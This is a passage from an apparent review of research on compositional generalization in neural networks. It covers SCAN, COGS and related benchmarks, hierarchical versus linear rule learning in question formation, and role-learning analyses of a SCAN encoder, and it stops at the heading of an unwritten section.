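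Some of these tests depend more on hierarchical structure than others. To interpret "hedgehog" as an object, a network can treat it like any other noun and put it where other nouns have already appeared. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalization in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates. A phrase in a new position has no such template, so it better tests whether a network has learned how phrases combine.

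### How SCAN turns commands into actions

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built SCAN, a dataset of 20,910 commands, such as "jump twice", each paired with the correct sequence of actions. The commands use 13 words, the outputs use six actions, and a few rules determine every output. In the table, X and Y stand for smaller commands, and the rules for "right" mirror those for "left".

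| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| walk, run, look, jump | WALK, RUN, LOOK, JUMP |
| X left | LTURN X |
| X opposite left | LTURN LTURN X |
| X around left | LTURN X, four times over |
| X twice, X thrice | X two or three times |
| X and Y | X, then Y |
| X after Y | Y, then X |

Take the command "jump opposite left after walk around left". The word "after" joins two smaller commands. "Jump opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN JUMP, and "walk around left" gives LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK. Because of "after", the walking comes first, so the full output is:

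LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

The first word of the command determines the last action of the output, so a network that translated from left to right would produce the wrong output. SCAN's structure is still shallow compared with English. No command is longer than nine words, and the grammar has no recursion, so it can't nest phrases of the same type inside each other without limit.

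### The original SCAN results

Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, five times each, and tested them on different splits of the commands into training and test sets. The table gives accuracy in percent for the version that did best on each split and for the version that did best overall.

| Split | What the training set leaves out | Best on this split | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
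| Random | A random 20% of commands | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Length | All 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 | 13.8 |
| Add "turn left" | All longer commands that contain "turn left" | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Add "jump" | All longer commands that contain "jump" | 1.2 | 0.08 |

The high score on the random split does not require much composition. When Lake and Baroni trained the best overall network on only 2 percent of the commands, it still got about 54 percent of the rest right, and with 4 percent it got about 93 percent right. But even the 2 percent sample contained every phrase in the test commands that "and" or "after" can join, eight times on average, so the network could succeed by joining phrases it had seen in training.

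On the length split, nearly all the correct answers were among the shortest test sequences, and accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. The networks may have learned to stop after about 22 actions, so the researchers also tested them while preventing them from stopping before the correct length. This raised accuracy from 20.8 to 60.2 percent in the best network for this split, but only from 13.8 to 23.6 percent in the overall best network, which suggests that stopping early explains much of the first network's failure but little of the second's.

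The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is more informative. Both commands appeared in training only on their own. However, the action LTURN also appeared many times alongside other actions, in the outputs of commands such as "walk left", while JUMP appeared only in the output of "jump" itself.

The network's vectors for "run" and "jump" show a related difference. The vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to that of "look", its nearest neighbor in the training set, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The nearest neighbor of "jump" was "run", with a similarity of 0.15. The network had apparently not learned that "jump" is the same kind of word as "run", and so did not apply "twice" or "around left" to it. This failure to classify a word is little evidence about whether the network had learned how commands nest.

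Adding a few longer commands with "jump" to the training set gradually raised accuracy on the others, to 38.3 percent with 8 added commands and 88.4 percent with 32. Lake and Baroni point out that a learner with a general rule for "twice" would not need any of these examples.

Even the successful networks made errors that are hard to explain if they had learned a general rule. One network that had learned to use "turn left" made 45 errors, all in commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It handled "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

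Lake and Baroni also found the problem outside SCAN. They added a thousand copies of "I am daxy", with its French translation, to the training data of a small English–French translation network. They then tested the network on eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. With "tired" in place of "daxy", it translated all eight correctly. "Tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions in training.

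### Doubts about SCAN as a test

*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by Lake, Baroni and Loula, replaced the isolated word with new combinations of words that the network already knew well, such as "jump around right". The networks generalized considerably better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the follow-up still concluded that they do not learn compositionally. The 2019 paper also describes a study in which convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors.

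A high score on SCAN may not mean much either. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argue in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. In natural language, the right choice for one word often depends on other words in the sentence, as a verb's form depends on its subject. SCAN's output actions hardly depend on one another, so a simple model can produce them without much composition.

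### How COGS represents meaning

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to English. The network receives a sentence and has to produce its logical form, a formula that states who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes

`cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1)`

Each number gives a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so x1 is the cat and x2 is the smiling. The formula means that there is a cat and that it is the agent of the smiling, the one who smiles. The theme of an event is the thing that undergoes it, like the lake in "The lake froze". An asterisk marks nouns with "the".

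The training set has 24,155 examples. The generalization set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 cases, including these:

| Case | In training | In the generalization set | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to object | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. | Lexical |
| Active to passive | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. | Lexical |
| Agent to theme | The cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. | Lexical |
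| Modified object to modified subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. | Structural |
| Deeper clauses | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. | Structural |

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two types of LSTM from scratch on COGS. All three scored 96 to 99 percent on new sentences of the same kinds as in training. On the generalization set, the transformer averaged 35 percent, the left-to-right LSTM 32 percent, and the bidirectional LSTM 16 percent. Generalization scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across runs that differed only in starting weights and the order of the examples, much as copies of BERT varied on HANS.

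Accuracy varied widely between types of generalization, which the averages don't show. Every run of the transformer was nearly perfect on the active-to-passive case, while every model scored zero or close to it on the three structural cases. Giving the models 100 examples of each critical word instead of one improved accuracy only on the lexical cases, and making the transformer five times larger did not help.

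Because 18 of the 21 COGS cases are lexical, a model could score about 86 percent while failing every structural sentence. An overall score below that therefore does not show any structural generalization.

Two of the structural cases test deeper nesting than the models saw in training. The training sentences have at most two levels of nesting and the test sentences have three to twelve, so the required outputs are also much longer. In 90.3 percent of the errors on these cases, the models ended the output too early. The models got at most 3 percent right even at three to five levels, which people can understand, although people also struggle with very deep nesting.

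These sentences also require position numbers that never occur in the training outputs, so a network has had no chance to learn to produce them. Kim and Linzen doubt that this is the main cause, because only 0.5 percent of the errors had the right structure but the wrong numbers. Still, a network that cannot produce the next number may make other errors, such as stopping early. The remaining structural case, a modified object that becomes a modified subject, does not depend on extra depth.

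### A prepositional phrase in a new place

In training, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects. The test sentence "The cake on the table burned" puts one on the subject. Counting from zero, "cake" is at position 1, "table" at 4 and "burned" at 5, and the correct output is

`*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`

The term `nmod.on` records that "on the table" modifies "cake". The last term says that the cake burned.

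Now suppose that a network has learned a positional heuristic, which assigns words their function by linear order: the noun closest before a verb is its subject. This rule works throughout the training set, where no phrase ever separates a subject from its verb. Here it gives

`*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x4)`

According to this formula, the table burned. A model that relies on the subsequence heuristic makes the same mistake when it accepts that "The senator near the lawyer danced" entails "The lawyer danced".

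Other linear rules give the right answer. A network that took the first noun as the subject would correctly pick the cake, but in "Emma said that the cake on the table burned" it would wrongly pick Emma as the subject of "burned". Success on simple sentences of this type therefore would not show that a network uses the parse tree.

The low scores also don't show that the networks followed the closest-noun rule. Kim and Linzen counted an output as correct only if it matched the expected formula exactly, so a network could identify the subject correctly and still be marked wrong for an error elsewhere in the formula.

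### Whether the format causes the failures

Several researchers argued that the low scores were due less to composition than to the details of the experiments. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) improved transformers' scores on such benchmarks with what they called simple tricks, which were ordinary changes to how the network is set up and trained. One such change is to give the network the distances between words instead of each word's absolute position in the sequence. When a sequence is longer than those in training, the distances are more likely to be familiar. The low scores of 2020 were thus partly due to particular settings, though an overall improvement can come entirely from lexical cases.

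*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) examines the formulas that networks must produce in COGS. COGS is supposed to test whether a network can work out a sentence's meaning, but its score depends on whether the network writes that meaning in one specific format. In the training outputs, the noun numbered x1 hardly ever has a prepositional phrase attached, and a term like `nmod.on` never comes first among the terms joined by AND. A network may learn these regularities as rules and then fail to write the correct formula for "The cake on the table burned", even if it has interpreted the sentence correctly.

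Wu and colleagues tested this by loosening the regularities. They inserted filler words such as "um" and moved some objects to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was sold". *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reports that these changes raised accuracy on modified subjects from 0 to 20.5 percent. The format therefore explains some of the failure, but most of it remains unexplained.

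A further change had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues added phrases such as "painting the spaceship" to nouns, including subjects. Accuracy rose to 24.7 percent when these phrases had their own label in the formulas, and to 82.7 percent when they had the same label as prepositional phrases. Moisio and colleagues object that the shared label makes "painting" equivalent to a new preposition. The training data then effectively includes prepositional phrases on subjects, and only the words "in", "on" and "beside" are new in that position, so the test measures lexical rather than structural generalization.

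They repeated the experiment, adding the phrases only to subjects. If the numbering and order of the formulas were the obstacle, this should have helped just as much, since the test sentences differ from the training set in their subjects. The table gives percent accuracy on modified subjects.

| Added phrases in the training set | Own label | Same label as prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|
| On subjects and objects | 32.0 | 83.8 |
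| On subjects only | 0.2 | 81.8 |

With their own label, the added phrases helped only if they also appeared on objects. Moisio and colleagues infer that the network could treat the new phrases and prepositional phrases as the same type only if both appeared in the same position. The 32.0 percent figure has a standard deviation of 17.6 points between runs, so its exact value is uncertain, but it is clearly higher than 0.2 percent.

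The format can still have a large effect. Moisio and colleagues tested transformers on questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", in which a question mark in the formula should stand for the recipient. In one version, the formula followed the word order of the sentence, so the transformers had to fill in the theme and the recipient before writing the term for "jacket". They wrote the question mark more than once in 63.2 percent of their outputs, compared with 18.1 percent in a logically equivalent version where the term for "jacket" came earlier.

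### Whether structural generalization is a reasonable demand

Yao and Koller (2022) concluded more strongly from the structural failures that structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models, the general class of networks that turn one sequence into another. Li and colleagues (2023) introduced SLOG, an extension of COGS that focuses on structure. It adds relative clauses and questions, and tests, for instance, whether a model can interpret a relative clause modifying a subject after seeing such clauses only in other positions.

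Others think COGS's structural test requires too much. According to Moisio and colleagues, Geiger and coauthors proposed in 2019 that a training set is fair if it shows each operation applied to every kind of input it is applied to in the test. By this standard, a network trained without modified subjects has no basis for interpreting them. Jabbar and coauthors (2025) went further, arguing that the test is not well-posed. They showed, among other things, that pretrained language models, whose ordinary training text includes modified subjects, interpret the test sentences without trouble.

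Moisio and colleagues reply that people understand subjects with structures they have never encountered, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a network. Kim and Linzen make a similar point about children, who probably do not hear modified nouns in every position but still learn a single rule for all positions.

The comparison with people is imperfect, however, because English speakers have had more evidence that the same phrases can be subjects or objects. They have encountered both with adjectives, possessives, relative clauses and much else. The COGS training set has only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases such as "a cat", and phrases such as "a cat on a mat". The last kind never appears as a subject, so a network could reasonably infer that the language doesn't allow it there.

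### More varied constructions in training

Moisio and colleagues tested whether this lack of variety causes the failure. They define type diversity as the number of different constructions that can form a phrase of a given type. "A cat" and "the dog" count as one construction because both combine an article with a noun. "A cat on a mat" counts as another. Adding relative clauses therefore increases the type diversity of noun phrases, but adding new nouns does not.

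They added constructions to the COGS training set step by step but never included a subject modified by a prepositional phrase. The table shows the average and standard deviation of accuracy on these modified subjects over 12 training runs. Each row includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training set | Example of an addition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More sentences, no new constructions | Mary saw a cat on a mat. | 1.7 ± 1.7 |
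| Phrases with "-ing" on subjects | a dog eating a bone | 6.2 ± 4.3 |
| The same phrases on objects | saw a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8 ± 8.5 |
| Adjectives | a big dog | 26.0 ± 13.7 |
| Relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4 ± 18.2 |
| Plurals | big dogs | 69.3 ± 12.7 |
| More verb tenses | a mouse that will walk | 73.3 ± 10.2 |
| Two invented constructions | dogs a1 a bone | 92.4 ± 1.9 |

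The sentences in the top row have about the same total length as the largest of the other training sets, so the amount of text does not explain the improvement. As a further check, the new tenses add variety to verbs rather than noun phrases. They raised accuracy by only 4 points, well within the variation between runs.

Most of the increase comes from natural English constructions, which is good evidence that the original training set was the main obstacle. The final increase, from 73.3 to 92.4 percent, is weaker evidence about natural language because it comes from invented phrases that place a single made-up word between two nouns, where a preposition would go. The labels for these phrases in the formulas differ from those of prepositional phrases, so the network still has to generalize, but less than it would without them.

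The scores are also not directly comparable with Kim and Linzen's, because Moisio and colleagues simplified the formulas and ignored the order of terms when scoring. These changes raised accuracy on the original COGS sentences only from 0.0 to 2.1 percent.

In a similar experiment, Moisio and colleagues compared lexical and structural generalization directly on 120 versions of SCAN. They withheld longer commands containing "jump", "opposite", or an invented construction that reorders three smaller commands, then added made-up verbs or constructions of the same type to the training set. In all three cases, accuracy was about 0 to 3 percent when they added few different verbs or constructions and rose to between 60 and 90 percent when they added more. They conclude that structural generalization is not inherently harder for transformers than lexical generalization. However, each withheld construction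 in SCAN has its own marker word, so the network could recognize it from that word alone, whereas a modified subject can start with any noun.

Results on SLOG were less uniform. Greater variety, along with changes to the format, raised average accuracy from 27.7 to 47.7 percent. These averages exclude questions that transformers already answered almost perfectly and sentences that require unseen symbols. Accuracy on subjects with prepositional phrases rose from nearly zero to about 35 percent, but accuracy on subjects with relative clauses rose only from 0 to 1.8 percent. Moisio and colleagues do not claim that enough variety would give transformers human-level generalization.

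As with HANS, much of the problem was in the training set. Fine-tuning may have activated knowledge that BERT already had from pretraining, but the COGS networks had no pretraining, so they must have learned the more general treatment of noun phrases from the added constructions. Before those were added, the networks most likely lacked the ability rather than failing to use it.

### Scores for newer models

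A transformer trained on the original SCAN splits still does about as badly as the recurrent networks did. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer separately on each split. It scored 99.85 percent on the random split, 13.58 percent on the length split and 0.40 percent on the "jump" split. It scored 3.09 percent in a column labeled "temp_or". The paper doesn't explain this label, but it probably refers to a template split that withholds "opposite right", since the paper discusses failures on new templates.

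The same paper reports over 99 percent on every split for a different system, which combines a transformer with a separate component that stores and applies explicit rules. Including the rules in the plain transformer's input barely helped, and it scored 15.86 percent on length and 0.03 percent on "jump". When Noviello and colleagues introduced small random errors into the rules, the combined system's accuracy on all of SCAN fell from 99.59 to 0.065 percent. The high scores therefore depend on having the correct rules available and are not evidence that a transformer discovers such rules by itself. The plain transformer's 0.40 percent reflects SCAN's training set as well as the network's design. Moisio and colleagues' transformers reached up to 93 percent on "jump" after training with 90 additional verbs.

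Large language models are harder to test in this way. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky warned in 2022 that a model's pretraining text may already include the withheld words. A fine-tuning set can restrict "hedgehog" to subjects, but the pretraining text almost certainly contains it as an object too. That text also contains nearly every common English construction, including subjects modified by prepositional phrases. A high COGS score would show that such a model can translate English into formulas, but not that it generalized from the examples in COGS.

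Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, tried to control for this by checking that a model was given the parts of a question before it had to combine them. The task is to translate questions about people and places into database queries. For example, a model might be shown how to translate "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and how to join two descriptions with "and", then have to translate a question that requires both.

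They measured performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing elements. The score was 0.45 on the easiest of three datasets, where the training examples cover up to 75 percent of the links between people and places in a full question. It was 0.26 on the dataset where they cover up to half, and 0.09 where they cover up to a quarter. Even with all the necessary parts in the prompt, no score on the easiest dataset exceeded 0.57.

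The test questions are mostly larger than the training examples, so the decline resembles the one on SCAN's length split more than the one on COGS's modified subjects. The models that Schmidt and colleagues tested also had to produce exact database terms, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with sentence structure. But scores were low even when the prompt contained every part, so the models probably had trouble combining the parts or writing the query correctly.

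## Positional rules that imitate hierarchical structure

When networks failed on modified subjects in COGS, their scores did not show which wrong rule they had applied. They may have used a positional heuristic, such as treating the closest noun before a verb as its subject. That heuristic uses linear order, but others can use absolute position. For example, the artificial grammars in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) include rules such as inserting a word at position 4.

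As with HANS, researchers can tell a positional rule from the correct rule only with sentences on which the two give different outputs. They also need a way to recognize each output.

### Two rules for forming questions

English yes/no questions meet both requirements. A speaker turns "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. This could mean moving the first auxiliary in the sentence, which is a positional heuristic, or moving the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires knowing which words belong to that clause. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, illustrate the difference with these sentences:

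| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main-clause auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move. | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

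The two rules produce different questions only when the relative clause modifies the subject. A relative clause on the object comes after the main auxiliary, so the rules still agree.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that people must have an innate bias toward hierarchical rules, because all English speakers learn to move the main-clause auxiliary even though they rarely hear questions of the last kind as children. Others dispute how rare such questions are, but researchers can leave them out of a neural network's training set.

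McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to either copy a statement or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end. The questions in the training set fit both the rule of fronting the first auxiliary and the rule of fronting the main clause's auxiliary. Some of the statements to be copied had a relative clause on the subject, so the networks had seen such sentences but had never had to turn one into a question.

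The networks often made unrelated errors later in the question, so McCoy and colleagues scored only the question's first word. The two auxiliaries differ in every test sentence, and most networks began the question with one of them more than 98 percent of the time. A score near zero therefore means that a network consistently moved the first auxiliary.

### Which networks followed which rule

McCoy and colleagues compared simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (a recurrent design somewhat simpler than the LSTM). Some of the networks had attention, which lets the decoder draw on the encoder's vectors for all the words. In location-based attention, the decoder selects positions without using the vectors at those positions. Content-based attention also uses the encoder's vectors to make the selection.

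They repeated the experiment with a second task, changing a sentence from past to present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" becomes "my zebra by the yaks swims" if the verb agrees with its subject, and "swim" if it agrees with the most recent noun. The table shows how often, in percent, the networks followed the hierarchical rule when the two rules gave different answers. Each number is the median of 100 training runs.

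| Network | Attention | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | Location-based | 43 | 0 |
| Simple recurrent | Content-based | 64 | 0 |
| GRU | None | 1 | 4 |
| GRU | Location-based | 78 | 0 |
| GRU | Content-based | 17 | 0 |
| LSTM | None | 2 | 4 |
| LSTM | Location-based | 5 | 0 |
| LSTM | Content-based | 1 | 0 |
| LSTM designed to build trees implicitly | None | 5 | 5 |
| GRU with tree-based encoder and decoder | None | 99 | 94 |

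Two of the networks that read word by word usually moved the right auxiliary, but in the tense task both made the verb agree with the most recent noun. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks' success on questions did not come from a general bias toward hierarchical rules. A researcher who had tested only questions could easily have concluded that it did.

Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs may come from the LSTM's greater ability to count words, which amounts to tracking their linear position. A GRU keeps the numbers in its running vector between −1 and 1, while an LSTM has a second vector without this limit, which makes counting easier. When McCoy and colleagues removed the limit from the GRU with location-based attention, its score on questions fell from 78 to 54 percent. When they added a limit to the corresponding LSTM, its score rose from 5 to 43 percent. A technical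 detail with no obvious connection to grammar can therefore change which rule a network follows. Chance can also change the rule, since scores for the simple recurrent network with content-based attention ranged from 17 to 90 percent across runs.

Only the tree-based network, which received the correct parse trees for both input and output, followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks. An ordinary GRU trained on text with the same trees marked by brackets scored only 35 percent on questions and 0 percent on tense. The tree-based network scored 5 percent on questions and 7 percent on tense when it received incorrect trees that always branch to the right. It needed correct trees that determined the order in which it combined the words.

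The trees did not restrict the tree-based network to hierarchical rules, since it perfectly learned to move the first auxiliary when the training examples clearly supported that rule. It was also the only network that often wrote the whole question correctly, doing so in 69 percent of cases. All the others scored close to zero, including those that usually chose the right first word.

### Longer training and the choice of training data

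The first studies of transformers on these tasks found that they also followed linear rules. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue that those studies stopped training too early. Developers often stop once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences no longer improves. At that point, the paper's transformers averaged below 40 percent on questions and below 50 percent on tense. With much longer training, average accuracy reached about 80 percent, and several runs were nearly perfect. Murty and colleagues call this late change structural grokking.

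Depth also mattered. Murty and colleagues trained transformers with two to ten layers, and those of intermediate depth generalized correctly most often. They also measured how closely a network that combines words along a tree could approximate each transformer's computation, and the approximation was closest at the depth that generalized best. But here again, the best-fitting trees came to resemble the correct parse trees in every transformer, including those whose outputs followed the wrong rule.

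Ahuja and colleagues found that the training objective makes a difference. Take the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", followed by its period, the question marker and the correct question, for a total of 21 symbols. In language modeling, the network learns to predict every symbol from those before it, which minimizes

−Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 21

In sequence-to-sequence training, the sum covers only the question, from i = 12 to 21. Among five objectives, only language modeling consistently led transformers to follow hierarchical rules across tasks.

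Ahuja and colleagues also removed selected attention heads (the components that move information between words) from a trained transformer and found smaller networks inside it, some following the hierarchical rule and others the linear one. Both kinds persisted throughout training, even when the whole transformer mostly followed one rule. They no longer coexisted when the training set included examples that only the hierarchical rule fits. A transformer's output can therefore follow a positional rule while part of the network computes the hierarchical one.

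Ahuja and colleagues attribute transformers' usual preference for hierarchical rules to simplicity. They wrote hierarchical and linear grammars for the training sentences and compared them using Bayes' rule, which balances a grammar's fit to the data against its complexity. Transformers tended to follow the hierarchical rule when the hierarchical grammar scored higher, and did not in a case where the linear grammar scored higher. This is a correlation over a handful of datasets, so it supports the explanation but does not establish it.

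In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the training questions the same and varied only the statements that the transformer had to copy. When none of these statements had a relative clause between subject and verb, all 50 training runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule for questions. When all of them had one, most runs learned the rule. Every run in both conditions was perfect on familiar kinds of sentences.

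The copied statements show that a verb can agree with a distant subject, even though they contain no questions. To predict "does" in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", a transformer has to keep track of "walrus" across the relative clause. This may also help explain the effect of the training objective. A network that only learns to produce the copy can take the verb from the input, whereas a language model also has to predict it in the original statement. But McCoy and colleagues' training set also included such statements, and most of their recurrent networks still moved the first auxiliary, so the data cannot be the whole explanation.

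When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of copied statements, some runs settled at 100 percent on the test questions and others at 0 percent, while many kept switching between rules during training. The outcome also depended on how many distinct sentence structures the copied statements contained. With fewer than 5, transformers handled only structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50 it reliably led to the hierarchical rule. This resembles the effect of adding constructions to COGS.

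In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) measured the probability that a transformer gives to a question's first word and to the complete question. An ordinary transformer favored the correct first word, but among complete questions it favored the output of the linear rule. Murty and colleagues and Ahuja and colleagues scored only the first word of questions, so their results may overstate how consistently transformers apply the hierarchical rule.

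DuSell and Cotterell then added a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Parsing programs use stacks to keep track of unfinished phrases. The stack in the most successful version could represent many analyses of a sentence at once, each with its own weight. Trained without parse trees, this transformer gave the completely correct question an average probability of 32 percent, whereas earlier networks trained without them typically scored zero. On the tense task, it was the best of the transformers they tested but still favored agreement with the most recent noun. A design suited to nested phrases therefore makes hierarchical rules easier to learn but does not guarantee that a network will follow them.

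### Learning the roles in a SCAN network

Question-formation tests show which rule a network's outputs follow, but not how the network represents position internally. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) investigated this in a GRU trained on SCAN. The GRU had no attention, so its encoder had to compress each command into a single vector of 100 numbers, which the decoder used to produce the actions. The network was correct on 98.47 percent of the test commands in the random split.

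Soulos and colleagues wanted to know whether this vector matches a tensor product representation, the sum of filler and role combinations. Earlier work with digits required researchers to guess the roles. Their tool, called ROLE, learns them in these steps:

1. A small LSTM reads the command and gives each word a set of weights over 50 possible role vectors.
2. The weighted average of those vectors becomes the word's role vector, rₜ.
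3. ROLE combines the role vector with the word's filler vector, fₜ, and adds up the results to approximate the encoder's vector as M(flatten(Σₜ rₜ ⊗ fₜ)) + b, where M is a matrix and b a fixed vector.
4. Training minimizes the squared difference between this approximation and the encoder's actual vector. An added penalty pushes ROLE to give each word a single role and to use each role at most once per command.

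The penalty applies only to ROLE. The SCAN network had already finished training, and nothing in its design favored an encoding of this form.

The researchers then gave ROLE's approximations to the network's own decoder to measure substitution accuracy. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Role scheme | Substitution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Learned roles, as weighted averages | 94.83 |
| Learned roles, keeping only the highest-weighted role for each word | 81.71 |
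| The same single roles, with the other vectors retrained to fit them | 92.44 |
| Wickelroles (the neighboring words) | 44.00 |
| Bidirectional position | 10.72 |
| Right-to-left position | 6.96 |
| Left-to-right position | 6.68 |
| Bag-of-words | 4.52 |
| Tree position | 4.31 |

The 92.44 percent obtained with single roles is more relevant to whether the encoding is symbolic than the slightly higher 94.83 percent obtained with weighted averages. A weighted average can vary continuously, so it could carry information that no fixed set of positions would express. With single roles, each word has one of a limited number of labels, and the approximation is still nearly as good.

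Tree positions did no better than ignoring order. This result rules out the tree scheme Soulos and colleagues tried, but not every tree-based scheme, because tree positions depend on how one parses the command.

ROLE is itself a network that takes the whole command as input, so it might be doing some of the encoder's computation and storing the result in the role labels. Each label can store only a little, because ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles when limited to one per word, and a choice among 16 labels carries at most 4 bits of information. But the labels depend on the other words in the command, so this is a weaker hypothesis than one in which a word's role depends only on its position.

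### What the learned roles record

ROLE gives its roles numbers without explaining what they mean. By inspecting the training commands, Soulos and colleagues wrote a set of 47 rules that predicts them. The rules give exactly the same roles as ROLE for 98.7 percent of SCAN commands, both in the training set and in the test set. This is how they label "jump around left after walk thrice":

| Word | Role | Reason |
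|---|---|---|
| jump | 11 | First word of the subcommand before "after" |
| around | 36 | Second-to-last word of that subcommand |
| left | 8 | Last word of that subcommand |
| after | 17 | Marks a command with "after" |
| walk | 4 | Second-to-last word of the subcommand after "after" |
| thrice | 46 | Last word of that subcommand |

Role 30 occurs only with the word "and". Role 17 occurs only in commands with "after", usually on "after" itself. The decoder could use these two roles to determine whether there are one or two subcommands and which comes first in the output. Most of the other roles record a position within a subcommand.

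These positions do not correspond to grammatical functions. In "walk thrice after jump around left", role 36 goes to "walk" because it is the second-to-last word before "after", but in the command in the table, the same role goes to "around". A scheme based on function would group "walk" with "jump", since each names the action that the rest of its subcommand modifies.

Soulos and colleagues suggest that using position may be more efficient than having a special role for repetition. Every SCAN subcommand has a last word, and "twice" or "thrice", when present, is always that word. The decoder can therefore use the last word to determine whether to repeat the action and how often.

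The scheme combines position with one level of hierarchy. It divides a command at "and" or "after" and counts positions from the edges of each part rather than the edges of the whole command, which probably explains why simple left-to-right and right-to-left roles fit so poorly. In SCAN, one division and a few positions are enough to identify every word's function, because a subcommand never has more than four words and never contains another joined command. A network that encodes only the division and these positions can therefore produce the same outputs as one that encodes the full tree.

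### Replacing one word inside the vector

Soulos and colleagues tested whether the decoder uses the individual words and roles by changing one constituent (a word combined with its role) at a time. To turn "jump opposite left" into "jump around left", they took the encoder's vector for the first command, subtracted the contribution of "opposite" and added that of "around". If their rules gave other words new roles after the swap, they updated those too.

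In this example, "opposite" has role 2 and "left" has role 26, while "around" has role 3 and changes the role of "left" to 22. Writing v(word, role) for the vector that a constituent contributes, the edited encoding is

e′ = e − v(opposite, 2) − v(left, 26) + v(around, 3) + v(left, 22)

If the decoder uses these constituents as the analysis predicts, its output should change from LTURN LTURN JUMP to LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

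The researchers also made several changes in a row to the same vector. One series began with "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice". The decoder gave the correct output after every step:

| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| None | RTURN RTURN JUMP three times, then LTURN RUN twice |
| run → look | RTURN RTURN JUMP three times, then LTURN LOOK twice |
| jump → walk | RTURN RTURN WALK three times, then LTURN LOOK twice |
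| left → right | RTURN RTURN WALK three times, then RTURN LOOK twice |
| twice → thrice | RTURN RTURN WALK three times, then RTURN LOOK three times |
| opposite → around | RTURN WALK twelve times, then RTURN LOOK three times |

Soulos and colleagues report that accuracy remained high even after long series of replacements, and that it varied by less than 1 percent (one standard deviation) across three runs. These replacements give much stronger evidence than a probe could. Replacing "twice" with "thrice" changed the number of repetitions in the right subcommand but not in the other, so the decoder must use the combination of word and role, not just the presence of the word.

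The researchers never swapped "and" and "after", because doing so changes many roles at once. They therefore tested whether the decoder uses words in their positions, but not directly whether it uses roles 30 and 17 to order the subcommands. This gap is important because that ordering is the most tree-like part of the scheme.

Despite this gap, the SCAN network clearly has a symbolic encoding that causally affects its output, although the encoding is not a full tree. Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of neural networks concerned symbols arranged in structures, and this network has discrete symbols in discrete positions. But someone who looked only for tree positions would have found a substitution accuracy of 4.31 percent and might have concluded that the network had no symbolic structure.

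Soulos and colleagues found much less structure when they applied ROLE to InferSent, Skip-thought, SST and SPINN, the four sentence encoders from the earlier study. Compared with a bag of words, learned roles reduced the approximation error by about 7 percent for InferSent, 21 percent for SPINN and 40 percent for SST, and slightly increased it for Skip-thought. They concluded that there was no evidence of compositional structure, which seems too strong for SPINN and SST, the two encoders that follow a parse tree by design. But they did not test whether the roles affect how well these encoders perform the tasks they are used for.

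### What positional roles predict for longer commands

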